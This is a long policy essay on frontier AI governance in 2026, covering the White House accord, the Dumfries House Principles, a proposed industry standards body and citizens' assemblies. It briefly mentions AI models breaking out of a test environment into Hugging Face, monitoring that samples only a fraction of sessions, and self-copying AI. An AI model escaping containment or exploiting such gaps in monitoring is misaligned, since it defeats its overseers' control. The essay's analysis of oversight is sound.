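Only a developer can promise to test or withhold its model, though a government can ask it to. Some developers therefore want the industry to write its own rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the strongest AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers police themselves. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) adds that he wanted the American government to back it, as either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation.

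Developers know more about their models than governments do. They hold the training records, the unreleased models and the staff who built them, and a government tester has to ask for all three. Trump made a version of this point in September, when he told reporters how hard it was for anyone to "get into these models", as Duball reported. Developers also have more money than government testers. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for compulsory vetting, puts the budget of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at $15 million and calls it inadequate. Hassabis wanted the industry to provide most of the funding for the body he proposed, so that it could hire leading researchers and pay for the computing power for large-scale tests.

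Industry standards are also quicker to change. A committee of engineers can replace an outdated test in months, while a legislature may take years to agree on one. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that events had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force on AI, and Congress was still deadlocked over what to do instead.

Finally, an agreed minimum would remove the penalty for caution. Suppose two companies finish comparable models in the same week, and each would like two more months of testing. A company that waits alone loses customers to its rival during those two months, so both release at once. If both agree to wait, they can finish testing without either falling behind the other. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all supported him. They gave nothing up by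 saying so, so their support proves little, but it is what one would expect from companies that would slow down if their rivals did. The agreement will hold only if each company can see that the other is waiting, and if every other capable company joins.

Two large companies did not want such an agreement. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thought each company should answer for its own products. Jensen Huang of Nvidia took a similar position at a meeting with King Charles in September. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’: King Charles Summons Big AI To The Palace* (2026) reports that days later he also said that if labs can't make their models safe, "we have to shut the labs down".

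Hassabis and his allies wanted public authority to back industry expertise. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on Washington to set formal safety standards and establish a regulatory body. So far, the government has not provided that backing.

### The testing framework that the White House kept private

The American government drew up rules for reviewing models in 2026, but it showed them only to companies. Trump's executive order of 2 June limited the government's voluntary early access to models to 30 days, down from 90 in a version he had postponed in May, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Officials then had 60 days to write a framework defining which models were eligible. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that officials reviewed a draft on 4 August with Meta, Nvidia,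 Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies, and had no plans to publish it.

A private framework can still do some good. Testers may find a dangerous flaw even if the public doesn't know what they were looking for, and a developer who knew the test questions could train a model to pass. Informal reviews were already under way. The government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model.

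However, the risk of cheating justifies keeping the questions secret, but not the definition of an eligible model or the steps of the review. A voluntary scheme relies heavily on outsiders noticing which companies fall short, and they can't do that without seeing the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supplied the word "baffling", objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported a more practical worry among companies, that firms left out of the briefing would not opt in because they knew too little about the scheme.

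On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to release the framework, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. It would also leave Congress to write laws without knowing how the administration was already reviewing models. The libertarian Cato Institute was also critical, and the headline of its *Cato's Londoño* predicted that a voluntary, unpublished framework "won't reassure anyone".

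### The White House accord

The agreement that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 is at least public. Trump posted it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On the same day, he ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the agreement, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the Seoul commitments, are not among the six.

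The accord has four points, which it calls layers of controls and audits. On 3 December the administration's AI task force and the companies set dates for them, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists those dates.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that they do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
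| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim to" hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

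According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer chose to check one in every hundred sessions in which its models try to reach the internet, an auditor who confirmed that it did so could still pass it, although a break-in during any of the other 99 would go unseen. The Seoul commitments at least asked companies to say how much risk was too much. The accord sets no such limit and has no clause like Seoul's under which a company must stop.

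The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company ignored them. A committee that hears directly from the people running the controls makes such warnings harder to ignore. But it is only as independent as its directors, and at companies like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, one person can decide who they are. The auditor's findings also go to the committee, not to the public.

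Trump called the commitments "morally binding". He opposes federal legislation on AI and told reporters that the companies should police themselves, so a legal duty was not available. The commitments rested on the word of six executives, given in public beside the president, and the embarrassment they would face if they broke it. The signatories said they were committed to the measures whether or not any law required them, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

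Fear of the government gives the companies another reason to keep their word. Forlini reported that in June the government placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls, effectively taking them off the market, and then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. An administration willing to do this can put heavy pressure on a company that ignores the accord. But it can also choose to do nothing, and the accord gives nobody else the means to make it act.

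Reporters disagree about whether the December deadlines are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them "binding deadlines", while the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes "official deadlines" in a "nonbinding accord". Semafor's wording is more accurate. LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what, if anything, would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

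The dates do make the accord easier to check. In January anyone will be able to ask Google or xAI whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. This is roughly the best defence of the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Two months earlier, Londoño had been scathing about the unpublished framework. The two verdicts are compatible if a voluntary scheme is worth having because outsiders can read it.

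Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks no voluntary scheme will be enough. He told NPR that reducing the harm requires "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the developers' race, whose harms fall on the public. The accord doesn't change liability, so a developer could complete all four layers on time and still owe no more than before to a company its models had hacked.

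### The Dumfries House Principles

The ten Dumfries House Principles of 4 December cover more topics than the accord but commit the companies to less. They came out of King Charles's September meeting with AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland and two months of confidential talks facilitated by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. One principle is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another allows only humans to decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or liberty, and requires them to use real judgment rather than approve the decision as a formality. The drafters also wanted international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems.

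The companies appear to have agreed to the principles without signing them, though accounts differ. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories". Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, reports that the companies helped to draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. IT-Online's launch-day article, *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), quotes the foundation's director and describes its aims at length, but mentions no signing or signatories. Royal sources told the Press Association that the companies had shown their support by helping to draft the principles and attending the reception.

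The difference matters little in law, since a signature on these principles would not have been enforceable either, but it makes the companies harder to hold to their word. A reporter who thinks OpenAI has crossed one of the red lines can't point to a page with OpenAI's name on it, and the company has no duty to report on how it applies any of the ten.

The participants did not see this as a failing. Hassabis said at the launch that he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said it was up to engineers to turn the principles into responsible practice, which meant settling who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning.

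### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Neither the accord nor the principles create a body to judge whether a company has kept its promises. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create one, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to a report by The Information, a technology news site, cited in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). No launch had been reported by early December.

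The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, says the White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order for one. The plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord five days after The Information published its story. The accord's opening principle, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", is much closer to their view than to Hassabis's.

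SAFA's main jobs would be to support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the accord, under which each company picks its own auditor and no one has defined what qualifies a person to audit a frontier model.

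The founders already share an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2023, just after several companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* lists the Forum's aims as advancing safety research, developing best practices and sharing information with lawmakers, academics and others. The Forum can recommend practices, but its founders did not set it up to check whether members follow them. The working group wants SAFA to have more power to act and perhaps a direct role in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was unimpressed, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

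The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI, which some members think lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests. The group also had not settled SAFA's membership or the definition of a covered model, and Stan notes that nobody had set out SAFA's enforcement powers. People discussed for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, has the expertise, but he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and would be helping to set standards for a company that the foundation oversees.

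### What stands behind FINRA

Comparing SAFA to FINRA makes SAFA look stronger than it is, because FINRA is formally private but draws its power from public law. A firm that wants to sell securities to the American public generally has to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a member, and an expelled broker loses most of its business because the law bars it from dealing with the public.

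If SAFA found that a member had released a model without the required tests, it could publish the finding, withdraw a certificate or expel the company. But an expelled company could go on selling the same model to the same customers. SAFA would also depend for its income on the firms it judged, and three founders who fell out with it could close it. FINRA's members fund FINRA too, but they can't escape its rulings by ceasing to pay.

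Defenders of self-regulation can answer that there are sanctions besides expulsion. Large customers might refuse to buy a model without a SAFA certificate, insurers might charge more to cover it, and a government department could write the standard into its contracts. But each of these depends on someone outside the industry choosing to rely on SAFA, and outsiders have little reason to do so until SAFA has shown that it will deny a powerful member a certificate.

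Another reply is that SAFA could come first and the law later. Zuckerberg said of the accord that it "isn't the only thing we will ever do", and California's 2025 law shows that legislators will borrow what companies already practise. In FINRA's case, however, the law came first. Congress passed a law in 1938 that allowed brokers' associations to regulate their members under the SEC's supervision, and brokers founded FINRA's predecessor the following year, knowing that the alternative was direct supervision by the SEC. SAFA's founders face no comparable alternative while the White House opposes new rules. This may explain why Bill Gates, whose company Microsoft helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

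### Antitrust and the smaller rivals

Because SAFA is an agreement among three of the largest competitors in the market and has no federal supervisor, it is also exposed to competition law. American courts usually tolerate joint technical standards if the benefits outweigh the damage to competition, so shared rules for reporting incidents are probably safe. But a promise to release models more slowly resembles an agreement to restrict output, which courts treat much more harshly. Companies would therefore be most nervous about making this promise, even though it would do the most to remove the penalty for caution.

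Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court held, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a private association could not override that decision on grounds of safety.

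Brokers worry less about antitrust law because courts have held that it doesn't cover much of the rule-making the SEC supervises. SAFA's founders could ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge their plans. A favourable answer would reassure their lawyers, but it would not stop a rival from suing, and a later administration could take a different view. An exemption from Congress would be safer, though legislators might well want a public supervisor in return.

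Competition law can also protect outsiders from a self-regulator. In September Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to the Straits Times, he said the dispute is not over whether AI needs guardrails but over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". His suspicion has precedent. Makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring once packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with recruits, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. In 1988 the US Supreme Court refused the steel conduit makers immunity from the antitrust laws.

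A frontier AI standard could shut out rivals even if no one packed the meeting with supporters. If each release required tests costing several million dollars, Google could easily afford them, but a small developer might have to give up. The rules might also assume that a company can monitor its users and withdraw its product, which is hard to do with open models because anyone can download and modify them. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that open-source developers in particular would struggle to take part in setting the standards.

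SAFA's founders have a reasonable answer on cost, since they could require tests only for more capable models. This would spare most small companies, but not one with a very capable model, which is the kind of competitor the founders have most reason to fear. Their answer on participation is weaker as long as three companies run the working group. Gomez is evidently willing to make safety promises alongside the companies he accuses, since Cohere signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the Paris Call in November 2026, but both times the invitation came from a government.

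## The case for open citizens' and civil-society assemblies

Supporters of citizens' assemblies ask Gomez's question about who gets to write the rules for AI, but on behalf of the public rather than companies. In September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, called for a worldwide assembly of ordinary people, independent of AI companies and national governments. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), they argue that it could slow a race that the companies and governments can't slow by themselves.

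### From bearing a risk to judging it

The argument starts from the principle that people who bear a risk should have a say in accepting it. A dangerous model can harm people who never bought anything from its developer. Sam Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice.

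An American AI model could harm a farmer in Kenya, who has no vote in American elections. Elected governments therefore may not speak for everyone at risk. Even for people who can vote, Lam and Solomun doubt in *Reclaiming Democracy* that elections alone still guarantee responsive government, partly because of the influence of entrenched economic interests. Tang says that Taiwan now convenes, for each category of AI risk, the people AI systems have harmed. This principle is harder to apply to a worldwide catastrophe, which would harm everyone.

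A second premise is that closed meetings favour those who profit from what happens in them. Austin's evidence comes from the autumn of 2026, when Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, then invited their leaders to sign the White House accord. The next morning the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation into several of the signatories, and within days he had joined Trump's AI task force. Austin concludes that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and keep antitrust law in reserve for any that slows AI down. Yet in one poll 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and in another 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards were put in place.

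The gap between public opinion and policy is real, but closed meetings may not cause it. Trump made his threat publicly, on social media, and would presumably have taken the same position at an open meeting. Polls are also weak evidence of what people would choose after thinking about it. Frazier's interview with Tang, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026), notes that polls give only broad indications of how people might judge particular proposals. Someone who tells a pollster that slower AI is fine may not have considered which medical treatments would arrive later.

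Assemblies are meant to supply that consideration from people with no company or office to protect. Claudia Chwalisz, who now runs DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes assemblies, told Stefanotti's Denizen podcast that members can't be thinking about re-election because they can't be re-elected. They also have no campaigns to finance, so lobbyists lose one of their main tools. A few members of a large assembly might work for Google or own its shares, but none would have a seat for that reason. The drawback is that members who decide badly face no penalty, since they have already left and voters can't remove them as they could a legislator.

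The weakest step in Landemore and Tang's argument is the last one, that such people's judgement can be trusted where that of laboratories and governments can't. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang object that if a laboratory hires the evaluators and sets their risk thresholds, the findings won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want verification combined with a witness every party finds credible.

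Assembly members have no motive to lie about a laboratory, but they can't see inside it. To find out whether the company was keeping to an agreed pace, the assembly would have to ask the evaluators, and its conclusion would be no more reliable than theirs. It could more usefully decide who hires the evaluators, what they look for and how much risk is too much. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey that fits this division of labour, in which Americans trusted independent experts on AI safeguards more than they trusted the federal government or the industry. The survey supports the assemblies' backers on whom people distrust, but respondents preferred experts to ordinary citizens as the alternative.

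### The assembly that Landemore and Tang propose

*Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) proposed a global assembly on the limits of AI, with local assemblies to work on policy. It cited the European Union, which had already run four panels of 200 randomly selected people each. The September 2026 essay gives the global assembly a more specific purpose. Its members would represent humanity's diversity, and laboratories and governments willing to slow down if others do would have someone other than a competitor to trust.

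Landemore had set out a procedure a month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She would prefer a long process of meetings in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time, so her plan has three tiers that run at different speeds. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from the technology, what it should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. Within months, models would turn the answers into a draft that shows where regions disagree. Then participants would discuss the draft online, in real time, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify the text, amend it or replace it. Landemore thinks the United Nations is the natural body to convene the global assembly.

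AI companies have tried parts of this on a smaller scale. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to deliberate online about harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them.

The August plan is hard to reconcile with September's insistence on independence. It starts on the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Meta, and Landemore suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise it. If the United Nations ran the final assembly, the companies would have a smaller role, but they would still gather the opinions and their models would summarise them. Landemore acknowledges the danger of this, citing an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that some models were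 more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth.

The result would carry no legal obligation and involve no delegation, on the scale that Abbott and colleagues use. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She expects defectors to lose diplomatic credibility, places in joint safety research and preferential access to chips and computing power. However, governments, not the assembly, would have to impose those penalties, and it is hard to see how anyone could threaten to withhold chips from the United States, since American companies design them.

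It is also unclear what setting "the pace" would involve. Two days before the September essay appeared, Tang (2026), in *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, told a Japanese broadcaster that not everything needs to slow down. Tang wanted translation tools to keep accelerating and computing power to be redirected from the least understood systems to uses known to be safe. An assembly that agreed would have to set different speeds for different systems.

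### How a citizens' assembly works, and where a convener can tilt it

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* reports more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. Their details vary, but most go through the same stages. Taiwan's 2024 assembly on scams and fraudulent advertisements made with generative AI is a useful example because Tang has described it closely.

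The authority that convenes an assembly frames the question its members will discuss. According to Tang, the Taiwanese organisers asked how people could solve the problem together, which left nearly every answer open. A government that asked "How can our country lead the world in safe AI?" would have decided before the first session that the country should race. A steering group that includes opponents of the convener can catch such wording, as can members who have the right to amend the question.

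The Taiwanese organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers, and thousands of people volunteered. Most people ignore or refuse such invitations, so the volunteers don't match the population, and organisers need a second draw to correct for this. Suppose 600 people volunteer for an assembly of 100, and 360 of them have degrees, in a country where 35% of adults do. The organisers draw 35 members from the 360 graduates and 65 from the 240 others. A graduate volunteer then has about a 10% chance of a seat, compared with 27% for a non-graduate. Taiwan drew 447 people using a similar procedure.

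Balancing an assembly's membership corrects only for the traits that organisers measure. If people who are frightened of AI accept the invitation more often, an assembly balanced by age, region and education will still over-represent them. Organisers can ask volunteers about their attitudes and balance those too, but choosing which traits to balance gives the convener another way to influence the outcome. Paying members and covering childcare also help, because they bring in people who would otherwise refuse.

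Choosing witnesses is the stage that a convener who wants a particular answer can exploit most easily, because members learn most of what they know about the subject from the people the organisers select. A briefing can be lopsided even if every statement in it is true, for example if four engineers describe the benefits of a new model on Saturday morning and one critic gets half an hour on Sunday afternoon. The problem is worse than usual with frontier AI because many of the people who understand the models best work, or used to work, for the companies that make them.

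Assembly members can protect themselves by calling their own witnesses. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes that people chosen by lottery oversee highly advanced AI, would add an open ledger of every hearing, vote and expert brief, so that outsiders could see who told members what. It would also divide the work among separate juries on safety, economic change, rights and shared global resources, with another jury to settle conflicts among them.

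**Small-group work.** In Taiwan the members met online in about 45 rooms of ten. An AI system in each room displayed transcripts, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. A proposal went forward only if everyone in the room could live with it.

Tang presents it as a merit that, under this rule, the most drastic proposals never advance beyond a single table. That is probably a merit for scam advertisements, but on frontier AI the rule would weigh heavily against a halt to the training of larger models, which some campaigners think necessary. If one person in ten could never accept a halt, about 65% of randomly filled tables of ten would include at least one such person, and the proposal would fail there even if the other nine supported it. The rule would block an unrestricted race in the same way, so an organiser who chooses it makes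 a compromise much more likely before discussion begins.

**Drafting and voting.** Someone must combine the proposals from all the rooms into one text. In Taiwan, small language models did much of this, and Tang estimates that human facilitators would have needed a week. Assembly members then usually vote on each recommendation. A ban with 70% support would pass under a two-thirds rule but fail under a three-quarters rule, so organisers should set the threshold before they know the count. They should also publish the totals and any minority view and, unlike the organisers in Edinburgh, leave the final wording to the members.

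Tang says that random samples of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 people tend to agree on the same thing. If so, two assemblies on the same question with different organisers should reach similar conclusions. If they don't, at least one may have been tilted, and someone should check the briefing papers.

### Organised groups and open hearings

Tang concedes that even a lottery for 10,000 people would leave out most of humanity, and wants other meetings at every level to feed into the assembly's discussions. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that lists about 30 supporting organisations, wants to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. It launched a white paper around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026. At the end of July it published recommendations for the next Dialogue, and in September it ran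 workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to hold assemblies.

The Dialogue is a better place for such an experiment than a leaders' summit because it has a standing source of evidence, the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel has 40 researchers from different regions and disciplines, and released its first assessment the week before the Geneva meeting. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Panel gathers evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policymakers. Finlay runs the non-profit Partnership on AI and co-led the Geneva session on safe and trustworthy AI.

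Connected by Data, the campaign's interim secretariat, had earlier worked out five ways to include citizens in such a process (listed by The Living Library). The most ambitious is an independent global assembly on AI. Organisers could also hold linked dialogues around the world, use technology to pool people's views, or add AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects. The fifth option, having citizens review summits and scientific reports, looks the most practical. A few hundred people could read the Panel's next assessment and tell the Dialogue which findings worried them, without any new treaty or institution. A permanent body may also become available, since Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that organisers were setting up a global assembly, which would begin with climate change. The Citizens' Track is still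 only a campaign, and member states can ignore its recommendations.

A separate argument for stakeholder assemblies is that their member organisations last. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research on AI and democracy for focusing on temporary bodies of randomly selected citizens, and calls for more attention to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or consumer group will still exist a year after a lottery-selected assembly has disbanded, so it can object if a ministry drops one of the assembly's recommendations, and it may have a lawyer to help.

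Open hearings let such groups put their evidence on the record. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) describes what the US Senate lost by holding closed meetings instead. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, organised nine "AI Insight Forums" where senators met technology executives and other guests. The press and the public could not observe, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. Hickok and Rotenberg, of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked Schumer that June to open the meetings and publish the briefing materials. The report that eventually came out of the forums stressed new funding for AI, had little about safeguards and mentioned data centres once.

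Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed, despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg think the secrecy contributed, because neither journalists nor the public understood the proposals well enough to push for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Many bills fail even after public hearings, so the secrecy may have made little difference to the votes. The lack of a public record is a more certain loss, because if an executive assured senators in 2023 that models would never break out of a test environment, nobody outside the room can hold the company to that assurance now.

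Hickok and Rotenberg want the new Democratic majority to start a series of public hearings early in 2027 and set a clear timetable for legislation. The witnesses would include workers, teachers, parents, civil rights advocates, independent scientists and people affected by AI systems. Senators would choose them, so the hearings would be open but not representative.

### Can lay people judge technical risk?

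The decision whether to release an AI model depends partly on how much danger people will accept in exchange for its benefits, and a biologist has no special authority on that. A randomly selected group meeting for a few weekends could not settle many of the technical questions for themselves, such as whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how, in 1976, a lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, heard months of evidence on genetic engineering and recommended safeguards close to those the scientists had proposed.

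*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together as AI governance. They apply to frontier AI as follows.

| Task | An example | Does it suit an assembly? |
|---|---|---|
| State values and acceptable risk | How much added danger of cyberattack is faster medical research worth? | Yes. The question is about what people want, and slow deliberation helps |
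| Diagnose a technical incident | How did OpenAI's models get from a test environment into Hugging Face? | No. It needs speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes dangerous details |
| Respond to an emergency | Should officials order a company to shut a model down tonight? | Only beforehand, by setting the limits within which officials may act |
| Review how institutions behaved | Did the company and its regulator act acceptably before and after the break-in? | Yes. Members compare conduct with accepted norms |

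Xiyue would therefore use assemblies at the beginning to state values and at the end to judge whether institutions had respected them. This role is more modest and easier to defend than setting the pace of frontier AI.

Questions of value and fact are still hard to separate. Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. One evaluator estimates the chance for a new model at 1 in 100,000, and another at 1 in 100. The members can't tell which evaluator is right, but they can decide what should happen when evaluators disagree. For example, they could require the company to wait until the more pessimistic one is satisfied. Assigning the burden of proof is also a question of value, and an assembly that doesn't answer it leaves the most important choice to whoever picks the evaluator.

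Reviews of past conduct raise a similar difficulty. To judge OpenAI's behaviour fairly, assembly members would need to know what its staff could have foreseen. Juries face this problem in medical negligence cases. They hear experts from both sides on what a competent doctor would have done, then decide whether the defendant fell short. An assembly could do the same if both sides had equal time.

### Leverage over companies

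Companies can ignore an assembly or stop consulting the public. Landemore complains that Anthropic did not consult the public on the new "constitution" it published in January 2026, which states the values it trains its model Claude to follow. A small internal team wrote the document with help from Claude and some outside experts, although the company had shown in 2023 that it could use principles from ordinary people.

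Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that the federal government buy only AI models that follow one of three constitutions chosen by a citizens' council. A lottery would select 100 Americans for two-year terms on this "People's AI Constitution Council". After three months of training, they would choose the constitutions from a pool submitted by companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. Developers could ignore all three, but Frazier expects few to give up federal business, and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

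Under this plan the council's decision would become a condition of a government contract, which is far stronger than a recommendation. This would still require an administration willing to buy on those terms, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI contracts runs counter to this. Control over information is also a problem. Experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, would vet those materials and evaluate the candidate constitutions. A council that learned about AI from the companies and from the government that buys their products might find it hard to imagine a constitution that neither wanted. The plan also covers only how a model behaves, not how fast a company builds the next one.

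### Activists and secrets

The worry that activists dominate open meetings is well founded, since Fung found that people with firmer views are more likely to attend. Citizens' assemblies can avoid most of this problem by choosing members through a lottery with a second draw. Community assemblies like those the Citizens' Track promotes still have it, because the people most eager to host a meeting on AI will often be those most alarmed or excited by it. Frazier's signature route is also easier for an organised campaign to use than for anyone else. But a meeting of activists does harm mainly when someone reports it as the voice of the public. Organisers who publish who attended, and which groups sent them, let readers decide how much to discount the result.

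Secrecy is a harder problem. Xiyue warns that giving an assembly the details of a technical incident could itself create danger, and several hundred people can't be expected to keep them private. Secrecy matters less for questions of value. Members don't need to learn how to make a biological weapon to decide that no model may give an amateur serious help with one. Hickok and Rotenberg note that even the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose subject was national security, recognised the importance of public hearings and an open record.

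Companies also call information secret because it is embarrassing or commercially valuable, and an assembly needs someone to distinguish this from information that would be dangerous to release. It could ask a few experts with access to the secret material to report their conclusions without the details. Members would then be trusting people whose evidence they couldn't inspect, but they would have better reason to trust them if they had chosen the experts themselves from a list that included the companies' critics.

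### The absence of China

An assembly drawn in proportion to the world's population would give about 170 of every 1,000 seats to people in China and about 40 to people in the United States. The Chinese government would have to let organisers recruit those 170 people and let them speak freely, but it has little reason to do either. Tang's involvement won't help, since Tang is an ambassador for Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

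Without China, the assembly is much less able to slow the race. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that Amodei has written that laboratories in democracies can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows. When he called for a slower pace in September, Trump dismissed his warnings as exaggerated. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly because Amodei also wanted Washington to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. An assembly that asked both countries to slow down could expect a similar reception.

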